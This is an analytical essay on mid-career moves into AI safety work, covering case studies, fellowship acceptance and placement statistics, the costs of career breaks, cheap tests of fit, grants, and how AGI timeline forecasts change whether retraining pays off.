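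In a 2026 postmortem, one person who had tried to move into AI governance blamed their failure to find work on a shortage of jobs in Canada and their own lack of hard policy experience. When an application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on, they had no good answer. They had seen a clear need for people who could translate between officials and researchers, and assumed that somebody would pay for it. They were still puzzled, because officials and researchers kept telling them they were well qualified.

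So people who retrain for any new occupation, not only machine learning, risk spending two years on training that leads to no job, because they start as beginners and compete with people who have experience. The case also fits poorly with Zurek's unpublished evidence that employers badly want people who combine policy knowledge with technical understanding, since this applicant had some of both. Employers may want the combination only in people who have already held a policy job, or the jobs may be in Washington, London and Brussels, where a Canadian can't easily take them.

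They don't expect to regret trying, because they enjoyed being good at something again. But a year after the internship ended, they had stopped keeping up with new research and no longer had the energy to continue.

### Two people who kept their old skills

In 2023, a 57-year-old urban planning consultant decided to work on existential risk after long talks with his son. He had 30 years of experience, had led organisations and large projects, and hadn't applied for a job since 1994. From late 2023 to the end of 2024, he spent about 740 hours on the career change. He took courses, attended conferences, talked one-to-one with about 140 people, and did some paid operations work as a contractor. He was able to do this because he still had a job with a reduced workload, a supportive family and no deadline for finding a new job.

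He applied for 24 jobs in 2024 and 27 more in the first four months of 2025. The 2025 applications led to seven work tests and to eight interviews with five organisations. After 50 rejections he got one offer, and in June 2025 he became operations director of MATS.

He says he offered MATS skills he already had before he started, and that he hadn't substantially improved them. But by then he understood the field, and people in it knew his work. He had spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a small research group, writing funding proposals. Three of his references came from work he had done since deciding to switch, and only one from his decades in planning.

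Marais, the web designer, has followed much the same advice. She lived on commercial work, which she says she treated like a side project, while she volunteered. She thinks the field asks for too much effort from people who want to enter it, and she worries that it may exploit those who feel they must work for free first. She still had no contract after six months, but the planner had no permanent job at that stage either, and it would be wrong to say Marais failed.

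These two cases show that using existing expertise can also be slow. The planner's search took about a year and a half, longer than many machine learning courses. But he was earning and gaining relevant references for much of that time, and he would still have had his planning career if the search had failed.

### What stopped them

A weak track record in the new field comes up in nearly all these accounts. The planner solved the problem with volunteer and contract work, but this had not yet worked for Marais. Volunteering probably helps most when it resembles the job a person wants and when a likely employer, or a friend of one, sees the result. The planner's new employers already knew of the groups he had worked with.

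It is harder to build a record without a mentor. One aspiring researcher complained of needing published work to attract a mentor, and a mentor to produce work worth publishing. The researcher also didn't want to leave a day job when getting in depended so much on luck. Ziegler avoided much of this difficulty because he could ask Amodei directly. The web developer had only heard Amodei on a podcast and had nobody to correct mistakes.

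Location mattered most to Möhn and the Canadian planner. Möhn rarely met other researchers in Kagoshima, and he didn't want to move for family reasons. The planner travelled to conferences in London and California, and after one of them he stayed for a week to work in the two places where MATS has offices. By the end of the conferences, people were telling him about jobs before they were advertised, though the conferences hadn't made him better at operations.

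When someone fails to find a job, it is hard to tell whether there were too few vacancies or their application was weak. The Canadian found few suitable jobs but also got no interviews for the ones that existed, so more vacancies might only have led to more rejections.

Exhaustion explains when people stopped better than why employers turned them down. The web developer and the Canadian both ran out of energy after about a year. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that seven of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 said they had reached a point where putting more into the switch no longer felt sustainable. Money and family support help people continue for longer, which gives them more chances. Being able to continue may have helped the planner as much as anything he learned.

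Nobody can rank these causes from six accounts. The people wanted different jobs in different years, and none of them knows how the employers made their decisions. Even the successful planner may be wrong about why he succeeded. He gives a lot of credit to networking, but MATS may mostly have wanted someone with 30 years of leadership experience.

### Whose stories get told

In *Not knowing how this ends*, a woman who left a 20-year aviation career in September 2025 points out that most accounts of career changes appear after something has worked out. When she wrote hers, she was still looking and had seen a few encouraging signs and many rejections. She listed possible reasons for the rejections, including missing expertise, poor networking and fierce competition, but couldn't tell which were true.

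This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging an activity only by the people who succeeded at it. Ziegler's six weeks became the case study in a widely read career guide, while the web developer who started on a similar path a few months earlier described the result in a few lines of an online discussion. Someone who read only the guide would think that short preparation usually works, because the guide includes nobody for whom it didn't.

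Published accounts of failure can't correct this bias, because they also come from a selected group. People who write a postmortem usually still read the forums and want to help others, while somebody who returned to a law firm after three rejections has little reason to post anything. Calculating a success rate would require figures on everyone who tried to switch, which the cases in this section don't provide.

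### How many applicants get a fellowship

Fellowships come closest to providing such figures, because their organisers know how many people applied. Zurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though this comes from her unpublished research. Pivotal, whose fellowship Khoriaty chose over Amazon, puts its acceptance rate at about 3% and the range for similar programmes at 1–5%.

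MATS was somewhat easier to get into in summer 2026. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. The table gives the figures by track, with percentages calculated from them. The rows overlap because applicants could choose several tracks, and an offer counts in every track the applicant chose.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share with an offer |
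|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| Everyone | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Policy applicants did worse than those in empirical research, so a fellowship may not be easier for the lawyer to get if she stays close to her profession.

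A career changer's own chance may be well above or below these averages. On the empirical track, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. Applicants whose experience was in a field adjacent to the work they had applied for kept 85% of their research marks, and those from a distant field kept 60%. A physicist with ten years of excellent research could therefore score below a recent graduate who had worked on language models.

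Applying to more programmes helps less than it would if their decisions were independent. Ten applications with a 3% chance each would then give a 26% chance of at least one place, but a weakness that leads one programme to reject an applicant will often lead others to do the same. Applications also take time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant records spending 22 hours on MATS alone, including 13 on questions from particular mentors, and getting no offer.

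A rejection is poor evidence that someone lacks ability. MATS (2026) compared the information in its fellows' applications with the ratings mentors later gave them. Depending on the cohort, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings, possibly in part because nearly everyone admitted had scored well, which left little variation to study. The test could still help identify people who can't program.

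Returning applicants also do better than first-time applicants. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some may have improved in the meantime or learned how to fill in the form. But people who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again than those who didn't, so the lawyer shouldn't expect a second application to more than double her chances.

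### Why placement rates mislead applicants

In one call for applications, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In another, it gave the same figure only for alumni who finished before 2025, which leaves out the newest graduates.

Someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know what share of all applicants end up working in AI safety. If 80% of the 126 people with offers in 2026 eventually do, that will be about 101 people, or 4.6% of applicants. Nobody has published what happened to the 2,077 applicants who didn't get offers. Some will get in through another programme or a direct application, so an applicant's total chance is higher than 4.6%, but we don't know by how much.

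The 80% placement rate also doesn't measure how much the fellowship helped, because MATS picks people who already have good references and evidence of ability. If 60 out of 100 fellows would have found safety work anyway, an 80% placement rate would mean the fellowship added 20 people to the field. A rejected applicant with a weaker record couldn't expect to match either the 60% or the 80%.

Surveys of alumni introduce more uncertainty. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* is based on replies from 72 people, 46% of those asked. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, or 78% in total. The share among everyone asked would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were working in alignment and 90% if all of them were. The true share is probably well inside that range, but people with good news are more likely to answer, so 78% may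 be too high. The total also counts independent research the same as a job, although Möhn's experience shows how quickly funding for it can end.

A newer survey had 123 replies, but MATS (2026) warns that it leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. It is more useful for learning what fellows thought they had gained. They most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Someone who learned the same material alone would miss most of these benefits.

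Past placement rates may not last, either. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. If 80% of them took safety jobs, the field would have to absorb 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than the 1,100 who worked at all organisations labelled as AI safety in the 2025 count. The number of job seekers is lower because some people complete two fellowships and others return to university, but organisations that already lack supervisors still seem unlikely to be able to hire so many. Applications are also rising. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), 2,210 people completed applications for the summer 2026 programme, compared with 1,184 four rounds earlier.

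### The audit of 17 programmes

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters looked for better evidence in the results published by 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to find the claims, then checked each figure on the programme's own pages.

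None of the 17 had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had decided how to measure success before a cohort began. LASR Labs, which trains safety researchers, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but has published no report to support the figure. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates get impactful jobs within six months, without defining "impactful" or giving the number of graduates.

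The audit covers only published evidence. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed studies of his programme's impact and kept them private. Neither he nor a representative of ML4Good who replied pointed to a published comparison that Thomas-Walters had missed. ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment, which has no comparison group yet. ML4Good plans to add one for its next cohort.

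Kidd also argued that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, even if they would have arrived anyway. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. If AGI is close, six months could matter a great deal. But these figures rest on participants' guesses about what they would have done otherwise, which people are not good at judging. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this determined would often have found another way into the field.

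She proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose a programme scores 2,000 applicants and accepts the top 120. The people ranked 115th and 125th are probably about equally able, so if many more of those just above the cutoff than just below it work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. Programmes already have the scores, and they could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn. The 63 people on the MATS waiting list in summer 2026 would be an obvious group to follow.

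Most cohorts are too small for this method, so several programmes would have to combine their data. Another commenter, who has rated hundreds of applicants and worked with ML4Good, objected that the method would not measure the effect on the best few participants, who may achieve more than all the rest together. Thomas-Walters answered that those people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Results for people near the admission cutoff are more relevant to career changers, because someone new to a field is more likely to be a borderline candidate than a clear standout.

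Some people suggested admitting borderline applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections count somewhat against a lottery, but not against looking up what happened to people who applied two years ago.

Advisers could be right to encourage people to switch even if the failure rate is high. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models a field with a fixed number of jobs. If applicants' abilities follow an exponential distribution, where extreme talent is rare, doubling the number of applicants halves the benefit of adding one more. If a few applicants are vastly better than the rest, the benefit falls much more slowly, and the field may gain from thousands of attempts that mostly fail, although the people who fail bear the losses. Nobody has measured which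 distribution better describes real applicants.

The same post recommends that employers publish how many people apply, reach an interview and get an offer, broken down by type of work and seniority. MATS breaks its figures down by type of work but not by seniority, so a 42-year-old lawyer can't use them to see how people with her experience have done. Before applying to a programme, she could ask how many mid-career lawyers it accepted last time, how many it turned away, and what both groups are doing now.

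## What a self-funded career break costs and how to limit the risk

A lawyer who applies for a fellowship while still practising loses only the evenings she spent on the application if she is rejected. If she resigned first to study, she may lose more than a year's income and then struggle to return to law.

### What a person gives up

The largest cost is usually lost pay. Suppose the lawyer takes home $80,000 a year and spends $50,000 of it. If she stops work for 18 months, she loses $120,000 in take-home pay. That total includes the $75,000 she draws from her savings and the $45,000 she would have saved, so the $75,000 isn't an additional cost. But the size of her savings does determine how long she can go without pay.

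Take-home pay leaves out pension contributions. If her employer pays in $6,000 a year, she misses $9,000 over the break. At a return of 4% a year above inflation, that money would have grown to about $23,000 by age 67. She may also have to pay for courses and conference travel, and in the United States she could lose her employer's health insurance.

The damage to her old career is harder to price. She has to explain a gap in her record, she falls behind on new case law, and her clients find other lawyers. Her partner may have to pay the mortgage alone, and both may worry about money while she is trying to study.

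### An illustrative calculation

In an illustrative example, ten people who each take home $80,000 a year leave their jobs, study for twelve months and spend another six applying for safety jobs. Each loses $120,000 in pay, so the group loses $1.2 million. If three get safety jobs and the other seven immediately return to their old jobs and salaries, the group has lost $400,000 per successful switch.

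Each of the ten people pays $120,000 for a 30% chance of switching, which works out to $400,000 per successful switch. The larger figure matters more to an adviser who recommends career breaks to many people, or to a foundation considering funding them. It depends heavily on the success rate, which nobody has measured. If one in ten succeeded, it would be $1.2 million, and if half did, it would be $240,000.

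The table changes the example in several ways but still assumes that three in ten succeed.

| Change to the example | Average pay lost per person | Pay lost per successful switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| The seven who fail need six more months to find work in their old profession | $148,000 | $493,000 |
| The seven who fail return at once, but earn 10% less for 15 years | $204,000 | $680,000 |
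| All ten study half-time for two years on half pay, then apply while working full-time | $80,000 | $267,000 |
| All ten study and apply in the evenings | None | None |

Studying half-time for two years costs as much pay as studying full-time for one year. Part-time students save money only because they still have a salary while they apply. Studying in the evenings costs no pay, but a year of full-time study is about 1,900 hours, which would take nearly four years at ten hours a week. People who plan to use their existing expertise rarely need to resign to prepare, because at that pace the reading 80,000 Hours recommends would take them five months at most.

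The ease of returning can matter as much as the length of the break. Returning to a job that pays 10% less costs $8,000 a year, which after 15 years adds up to as much as the whole break. An accountant might find a similar job within weeks, while a partner in a law firm may never regain her old position. People who learn machine learning may find a better-paid job in industry even if no safety organisation hires them, and so recover some of the cost. Someone who spent the year studying AI policy has fewer employers to fall back on.

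### Research on retraining in mid-life

Economists have studied mid-life retraining mostly among displaced workers, who lost long-held jobs through no fault of their own and are unlikely to get them back. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005), in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, examined 65,000 workers in Washington State who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994. About 15% of them completed at least one community college course. Among those aged 35 or over, a year's worth of courses raised later earnings by about 7% for men and 10% for women. Quantitative courses raised older men's earnings by about 10% and older women's by more, while other courses added 3–5%.

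These results should reassure a 42-year-old who wonders whether she is too old to learn a technical subject. They are less reassuring about whether she can afford to. Jacobson and colleagues use a standard formula for when retraining pays:

δ × (1 − (1 + r)^−N) / r > C

Here δ is the yearly rise in pay, r is the interest rate after inflation, N is the number of working years left and C is the cost of retraining, including lost pay. Their example is a $10,000 course that raises pay by $2,000 a year. At 2% interest, a 30-year-old with 35 working years left gains $40,000 overall, and a 50-year-old with 15 left gains $15,700.

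The lawyer would have 23.5 working years left after her break. If she were certain to succeed, she would need to earn about $8,000 a year more than before to recover $120,000 at 4% interest. With a 30% chance of success, and no gain if she failed, she would need nearly $27,000 a year more. Few safety nonprofits would pay her that much more, so she should treat the break as money spent on a chance to do good and not expect to earn it back.

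Displaced workers did much better financially. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that older men got back $2.27 for every dollar they put into retraining, and older women $3.05. But taxpayers covered most of the tuition, and many of these workers had little pay to lose because they were already unemployed, whereas the lawyer would be giving up a salary. While studying full-time, older workers earned 75% less than similar people who didn't enrol. That probably overstates how much pay they lost by studying, since some may have enrolled only because they couldn't find work.

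*Further Education During Unemployment* (Leung and Pei, 2023), a larger and more recent study, has the same limitation. It compared nearly 72,000 people in Ohio who enrolled at a public college or technical centre within two years of losing a job with similar unemployed people who didn't. Those who enrolled earned less for the first two years, but at least 6% more in the third and fourth. Among the earliest group, the gain had reached 13% after ten years. Most of the gain came from a higher chance of having a job, which wouldn't benefit someone who already has one.

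The gains in Ohio came mainly from people who trained for a new industry and then found work in it, especially in healthcare. So people can successfully change occupation in mid-life, at least when many employers are hiring. An economist told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that retraining for a specific occupation is hit-or-miss unless there may be a vacancy at the end, as in an apprenticeship. AI safety has far fewer vacancies than healthcare, which is a reason to prefer a fellowship or an employer's own training to studying alone.

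Jacobson and colleagues also warn that people who choose to retrain are probably those who expect to gain most from it, and that people drawn in by a larger subsidy would gain less. Similarly, if an adviser talks a hesitant lawyer into a career break, she will probably do worse than someone who was already determined to take one.

Research on job loss gives some idea of the risk for people who can't return to their old work. According to The Hamilton Project (2016), displaced workers who end up in lower-paid jobs earn about 20% less than they would have in their old ones, a loss of about $220,000 over the rest of their working lives. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson found that such losses depend more on how much the mix of skills changes than on whether the industry or job title does. This suggests that a lawyer would keep much of her earning power if she joined a regulator,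 but would lose more of it if she became a junior programmer, even at her current company.

Someone who leaves by choice can choose a good time to go and stay on good terms with her employer, so she will probably lose less than displaced workers do. People who change occupation voluntarily tend to lose little of the value of their skills. But many of them already have a job offer when they leave, and someone starting a self-funded career break usually doesn't.

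### Leaving the job or keeping it

People who leave their jobs to retrain can concentrate, which matters most if they are studying machine learning. Debugging an experiment may take a whole day, and someone with only an hour in the evening can spend most of it remembering where the problem was. People who leave also finish retraining sooner and can accept a full-time fellowship at short notice. The woman who left aviation after 20 years said that while she was still working, she didn't have the mental space to imagine doing anything else.

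Resigning also shows commitment, which many employers in this field look for. But it doesn't show that a person can do the work, and an employer may see only an unexplained gap. The lawyer could show both commitment and ability by writing a paper in the evenings while keeping her salary.

Keeping the job also leaves more time for a lucky opening to come up. The urban planner who joined MATS could afford his long search because he was still earning. Someone living on savings might have had to stop before the offer came, or take a poor job. An applicant who is still employed also has no current gap on her CV and can turn down bad terms.

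Most people who want to use their existing skills have a much stronger case for keeping their job. Those who want to retrain in machine learning have a better reason to leave, because part-time study could take years, but even they should find out as much as they can before they resign.

### A ladder of cheap tests

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends a "ladder" of tests, starting with the cheapest. After each test, people reconsider their options and go on to the next only if the path still looks promising. It suggests roughly these steps:

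1. Read about the work for two to five hours.
2. Spend two hours talking to someone who does it, and another two asking a friend for an outside view.
3. Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two, which takes about 20 hours.
4. Spend one to four weeks on a project, a volunteer role or job applications.
5. Only then commit to something that takes two to 24 months, such as an internship or a degree.

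The first three steps take less than 30 hours. Many people considering a career break go almost straight to the fifth. For the lawyer, the fourth step towards machine learning might be a short programming course followed by an attempt to run the code from a published paper. If she dreaded it, she would have lost a few weeks. For policy work, she could spend the same time writing a response to a government consultation and asking someone at a think tank to criticise it.

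Such tests aren't very accurate. 80,000 Hours cites a review of a century of hiring research in which structured interviews, the best method, had a correlation of only 0.42 with later job performance. Work samples, which are closest to a trial project, had a correlation of 0.33. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to average at least five experts' opinions of their chances rather than rely on one.

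Even a test this weak is useful when the next step costs $120,000. Suppose 100 people like the ten in the example each take a month of unpaid leave to do a project, at a cost of about $6,700 each, and only the 50 with the best results go on to the full break. If projects predicted success as well as work samples predict job performance, and both followed a bell curve, about 39% of those 50 would succeed, compared with 30% without the test. The cost per successful switch would fall from $400,000 to about $340,000, or to about $305,000 if they did the project during paid holiday.

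The 50 who stop benefit most, because they lose $6,700 each instead of $120,000. But about ten of them would have succeeded if they had continued, so the field gains fewer people. A test that predicted nothing would be worse than no test, raising the cost per switch to about $444,000. A good test is therefore a project that closely resembles the job, judged by someone who does that job.

80,000 Hours suggests that people stop investigating when their best guess no longer changes or they have used up the time they set aside. They need less certainty for a step they can easily reverse. A lawyer with a guaranteed job to return to could reasonably start a three-month fellowship after much less testing than one who would have to give up a partnership.

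### Applying before studying

The people in the example apply only after a year of study, but they could send a few applications while they still have jobs. 80,000 Hours recommends applying for many jobs as an experiment, because employers have seen who succeeds and are usually the best judges of who will. If one of the three successful people got an offer this way, the group would save $120,000, and the cost per successful switch would fall to $360,000.

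An early application is useful even if it fails. Suppose the lawyer applies for four policy jobs and two research fellowships. If she reaches the final round for two of the policy jobs but does badly in both fellowships' coding tests, she has learned a lot about where to put her effort. If nobody interviews her, she has learned less, since many strong applicants are also rejected at that stage. Returning applicants to MATS do better than first-time ones, so an early rejection there doesn't seem to hurt later chances.

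### Negotiated leave

Unpaid leave with a guaranteed return protects a person from a long search for work in the old profession and from lower pay on return, two of the costs in the table. Before she goes, the lawyer should get her return date, position and salary in writing. She should also ask whether her pension and insurance will continue, and whether she may publish or do paid work elsewhere.

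Few employers will hold a job open for 18 months, but some may hold it for three, which is long enough for many fellowships. An employer who refuses unpaid leave might agree to a four-day week or a secondment. Asking carries some risk because the employer learns that the employee may quit, so it is safer to do the first few tests before asking.

### Transition grants

A grant can cover part of the lost pay. If a funder gave each of the ten people $60,000, they would each lose half as much. The cost per successful switch, including the funder's money, would still be $400,000, but people with small savings would bear less of the risk, and more of them could afford to try.

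The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many small grants for AI safety, is closing. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing head says that other funders now give career transition grants on a large scale. Most of the fund's remaining money will go out through Lightcone Commons, where several donors choose projects together and individuals can apply. Its first round is expected to give out $15–25 million, and new rounds are planned about every three months.

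EA Funds, which hosted the old fund, has launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It also takes applications from individuals and typically gives less than $150,000. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for only eight breaks like those in the example. It mainly aims to help people start new organisations, because it thinks the field already has many more ways to train people. So a lawyer who proposes a legal clinic for AI whistleblowers may have a better chance than one who asks for a year's living costs. The fund warns that replies will be slow at first, so applicants should apply well before they intend to resign.

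A grant refusal is weak evidence about the applicant. *Closing the LTFF* explains that grants to individuals could be legally complicated and that this affected what the fund's head was willing to consider. In a discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a representative guessed that the fund's managers made explicit estimates for only 5–20% of grants, though they also used other methods. A good applicant may have asked for something the fund didn't want to pay for. A refusal that includes specific criticism of the applicant's work deserves more attention.

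A grant doesn't prove that the plan is good, either. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and hopes that a few will make up for the rest. That approach is reasonable for a fund that makes hundreds of grants, but it is riskier for the lawyer, who has only one career.

### Deciding when to stop

A person who has spent $100,000 on a career change will find it hard to stop, because another $20,000 seems small by comparison and an offer might come next month. If, before she starts, she decides what would make her give up, she will judge more clearly.

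Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, had a loose rule of this kind. He would leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and funders had turned him down twice. The rule depended on other people's decisions rather than on how discouraged he felt, and it allowed for one mistaken refusal. Two refusals are still not much evidence, because if funders rejected 70% of good applicants at random, about half of them would be refused twice in a row.

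Bailey also gave up one kind of work without leaving the field. After accepting six months' funding to study the inner workings of models, he learned during a two-week research sprint that he wasn't suited to it. He helped a colleague with engineering tasks, then moved to testing models and got a job with the UK government's AI task force. If he had done the sprint before accepting the money, he could have switched to testing models sooner.

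His rule set no limit on time or money, but someone living on savings needs both limits. With $100,000 saved and spending of $50,000 a year, the lawyer could live for 18 months and still have $25,000 left, enough for six months of looking for legal work. She might start looking when her savings fall to $25,000, or after 12 months if no employer has taken her beyond the first round. She should agree these limits with her partner, who shares the risk.

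Stopping earlier saves money, but some people will quit who would have succeeded. In the example, if the seven who fail had gone back to work after 12 months instead of 18, the cost per successful switch would have fallen from $400,000 to about $307,000, provided the earlier limit didn't also stop any of the three who succeeded. The limit should depend on how much each further month costs. The lawyer might allow herself a year if she is living on savings, but she could keep applying for several years if she still has her job.

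## How the time left before advanced AI changes the choice

Someone who is able to spend years retraining may still finish too late to make much use of it. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2029, a lawyer who finishes three years of retraining that winter will have almost no time to contribute. If AI can't do that until 2050, she will have about twenty years to use what she learned.

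### The break-even point

Let T be the number of years, counted from today, in which a person's work can make a difference, and let L be the number of years she would spend training. Let r be what she would contribute per year after training, divided by what she would contribute per year if she started safety work now. Starting now gives her T years of contribution, and training first gives her r(T − L). Training is therefore better when

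r(T − L) > T

For r greater than 1, this is the same as

T > Lr/(r − 1)

If training wouldn't raise her yearly contribution, she shouldn't train, however many years are left. The table shows how many years must be left for training to increase her total contribution.

| Contribution per year after training | 3 months' training | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% higher (r = 1.3) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 13 | 26 |
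| 50% higher (r = 1.5) | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Twice as high (r = 2) | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Three times as high (r = 3) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

In its primer, 80,000 Hours claims that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is "probably a good deal". It argues that AGI might arrive in three to five years and that unusually good opportunities will probably continue for one to ten years afterwards, which gives a total of 4 to 15 years. A year's training for a 30% gain increases a person's total output if more than 4.3 years are left, so the claim holds over nearly the whole range. Three years' training for the same gain requires more than 13 years, which is near the top of the range.

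The claim is weaker at the short end of the window. With five years left, a year of training raises a person's total contribution by only 4%, from 5 years' worth of work to 5.2. With 15 years left she gains 21%, but with two years left she loses 35%. The window has also moved, because the primer's newest evidence dates from the end of 2024. If AGI is still due when 80,000 Hours then expected it, the window is now about 2 to 13 years, and the year of training reduces her total contribution if AGI arrives in the first fifth of that window.

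80,000 Hours doesn't say how often a year of study makes someone 30% more productive than she would otherwise have been. People also learn on the job, so the comparison should be with someone who has spent that year working. And a lawyer who retrains in machine learning is starting a different kind of work, so at first her r could easily be below 1. Suppose she trains for two years, then for two years contributes 80% as much per year as she could have as a lawyer, and after that contributes twice as much. She would break even 6.4 years after starting her training, compared with four years if she were twice as useful as soon as she finished.

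The orthodontist has few skills to transfer, so r is very large for her, and training is worthwhile if she can finish it with some time left before advanced AI arrives.

### The chance of being hired

So far the formula assumes that she gets a job either way. If her chance of being hired is q now and p after training, training is better when

pr(T − L) > qT

Here pr/q replaces r. Suppose three months of reading and conversation would raise the lawyer's chance of a policy job from 10% to 20% without making her any better at the job. Then pr/q is 2, and the three months are worthwhile if more than six months are left. Short preparation that addresses an employer's main objection is worth doing on almost any timeline.

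Retraining can instead lower her chance of getting a job in AI safety. Suppose she has a 30% chance of policy work now and would have a 10% chance of a research post after two years' study. With eight years left before advanced AI, retraining would be the better choice only if she would do more than four times as much good per year in research as in policy. These percentages are invented, but she can substitute her own guesses.

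If job hunting takes nine months on either route, the break-even point for a year's training at 30% rises from 4.3 years to 5.1. Someone whom no safety organisation will currently hire gives up no safety work by studying. She may lose salary, but her q is close to zero, so anything that gives her a real chance of doing safety work before time runs out is an improvement. The formula is most useful to people who have an offer, or could probably get one, and are wondering whether to study first.

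### AGI as an early retirement

Economists worked out most of this reasoning in the 1960s for ordinary careers. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) treats training as an investment. Young people should train more than old people, even if both learn equally fast, because they have longer to collect the return. The formula that Jacobson and colleagues apply to displaced workers is based on the same approach.

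Yoram Ben-Porath made this precise in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (1967). In his model a person divides her time between earning and learning. With N working years left, a skill that adds one dollar a year to her pay is worth

(1 − e^(−(i + d)N)) / (i + d)

dollars today, where i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the skill loses value. As N shrinks, the value falls towards zero, so people in the model learn less and less as they approach retirement. If both rates are zero, the expression is simply N, which is why the break-even formula can count years without discounting them.

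AGI may end a skill's useful life as retirement does, but for everyone at once. With i + d at 5%, a skill worth a dollar a year is worth about $17.70 to a 24-year-old who will retire at 67, and $14.30 to a 42-year-old. If its value ends in five years, it is worth $4.40 to both. Short timelines remove the advantage young people have from more working years ahead. Young people still give up less by studying, and that difference matters more when time is short.

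### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date he thought this was as likely to happen before as after, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved these estimates slightly earlier and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

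Forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive partly because they define it differently, and an AI that replaces software engineers can't necessarily do a lawyer's job. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's question defined AGI as AI that beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which in October predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the community estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" but October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to pass harder tests.

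People who run AI companies give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In December 2025 he said five to ten. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, after AI helped to produce a number of scientific results. Nobody has independently checked many of these results. Both men know the technology well, and both benefit if people believe it will soon be powerful. Hassabis has also said that he sometimes speaks urgently to make governments and the public take the technology seriously.

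They may still be closer to the truth than the panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had been more optimistic than most of the institute's panel. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it had reached 94% by September.

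This is a good reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but not to replace it with 2028. Todd was mostly scoring forecasts of benchmarks and company revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and national income by now. A career changer has until AI can do her work in a real organisation, which may be well after it can solve the hardest problems in a test.

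Forecasts of early dates have been wrong too. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* advised people on how to live and work if AGI was three years away, in 2027. In February 2026 its author moved the date to the end of 2029, because some of the predictions for 2025 had been too bullish. For someone who took the original date literally, a two-year master's would have been worthwhile only if it tripled her yearly contribution, whereas on the revised date an increase of two thirds would have been enough.

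The table shows how high r would have to be if each forecaster's central date were exactly right, counting from the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Years left | One year's training | Three years' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo): AI replaces software engineers, mid-2028 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Never pays |
| Hassabis: AGI in 2028 or 2029 | 2.5 | 1.7 | Never pays |
| Metaculus: first general AI system, October 2032 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
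| Forecasting Research Institute panel: AGI, 2050 | 24 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

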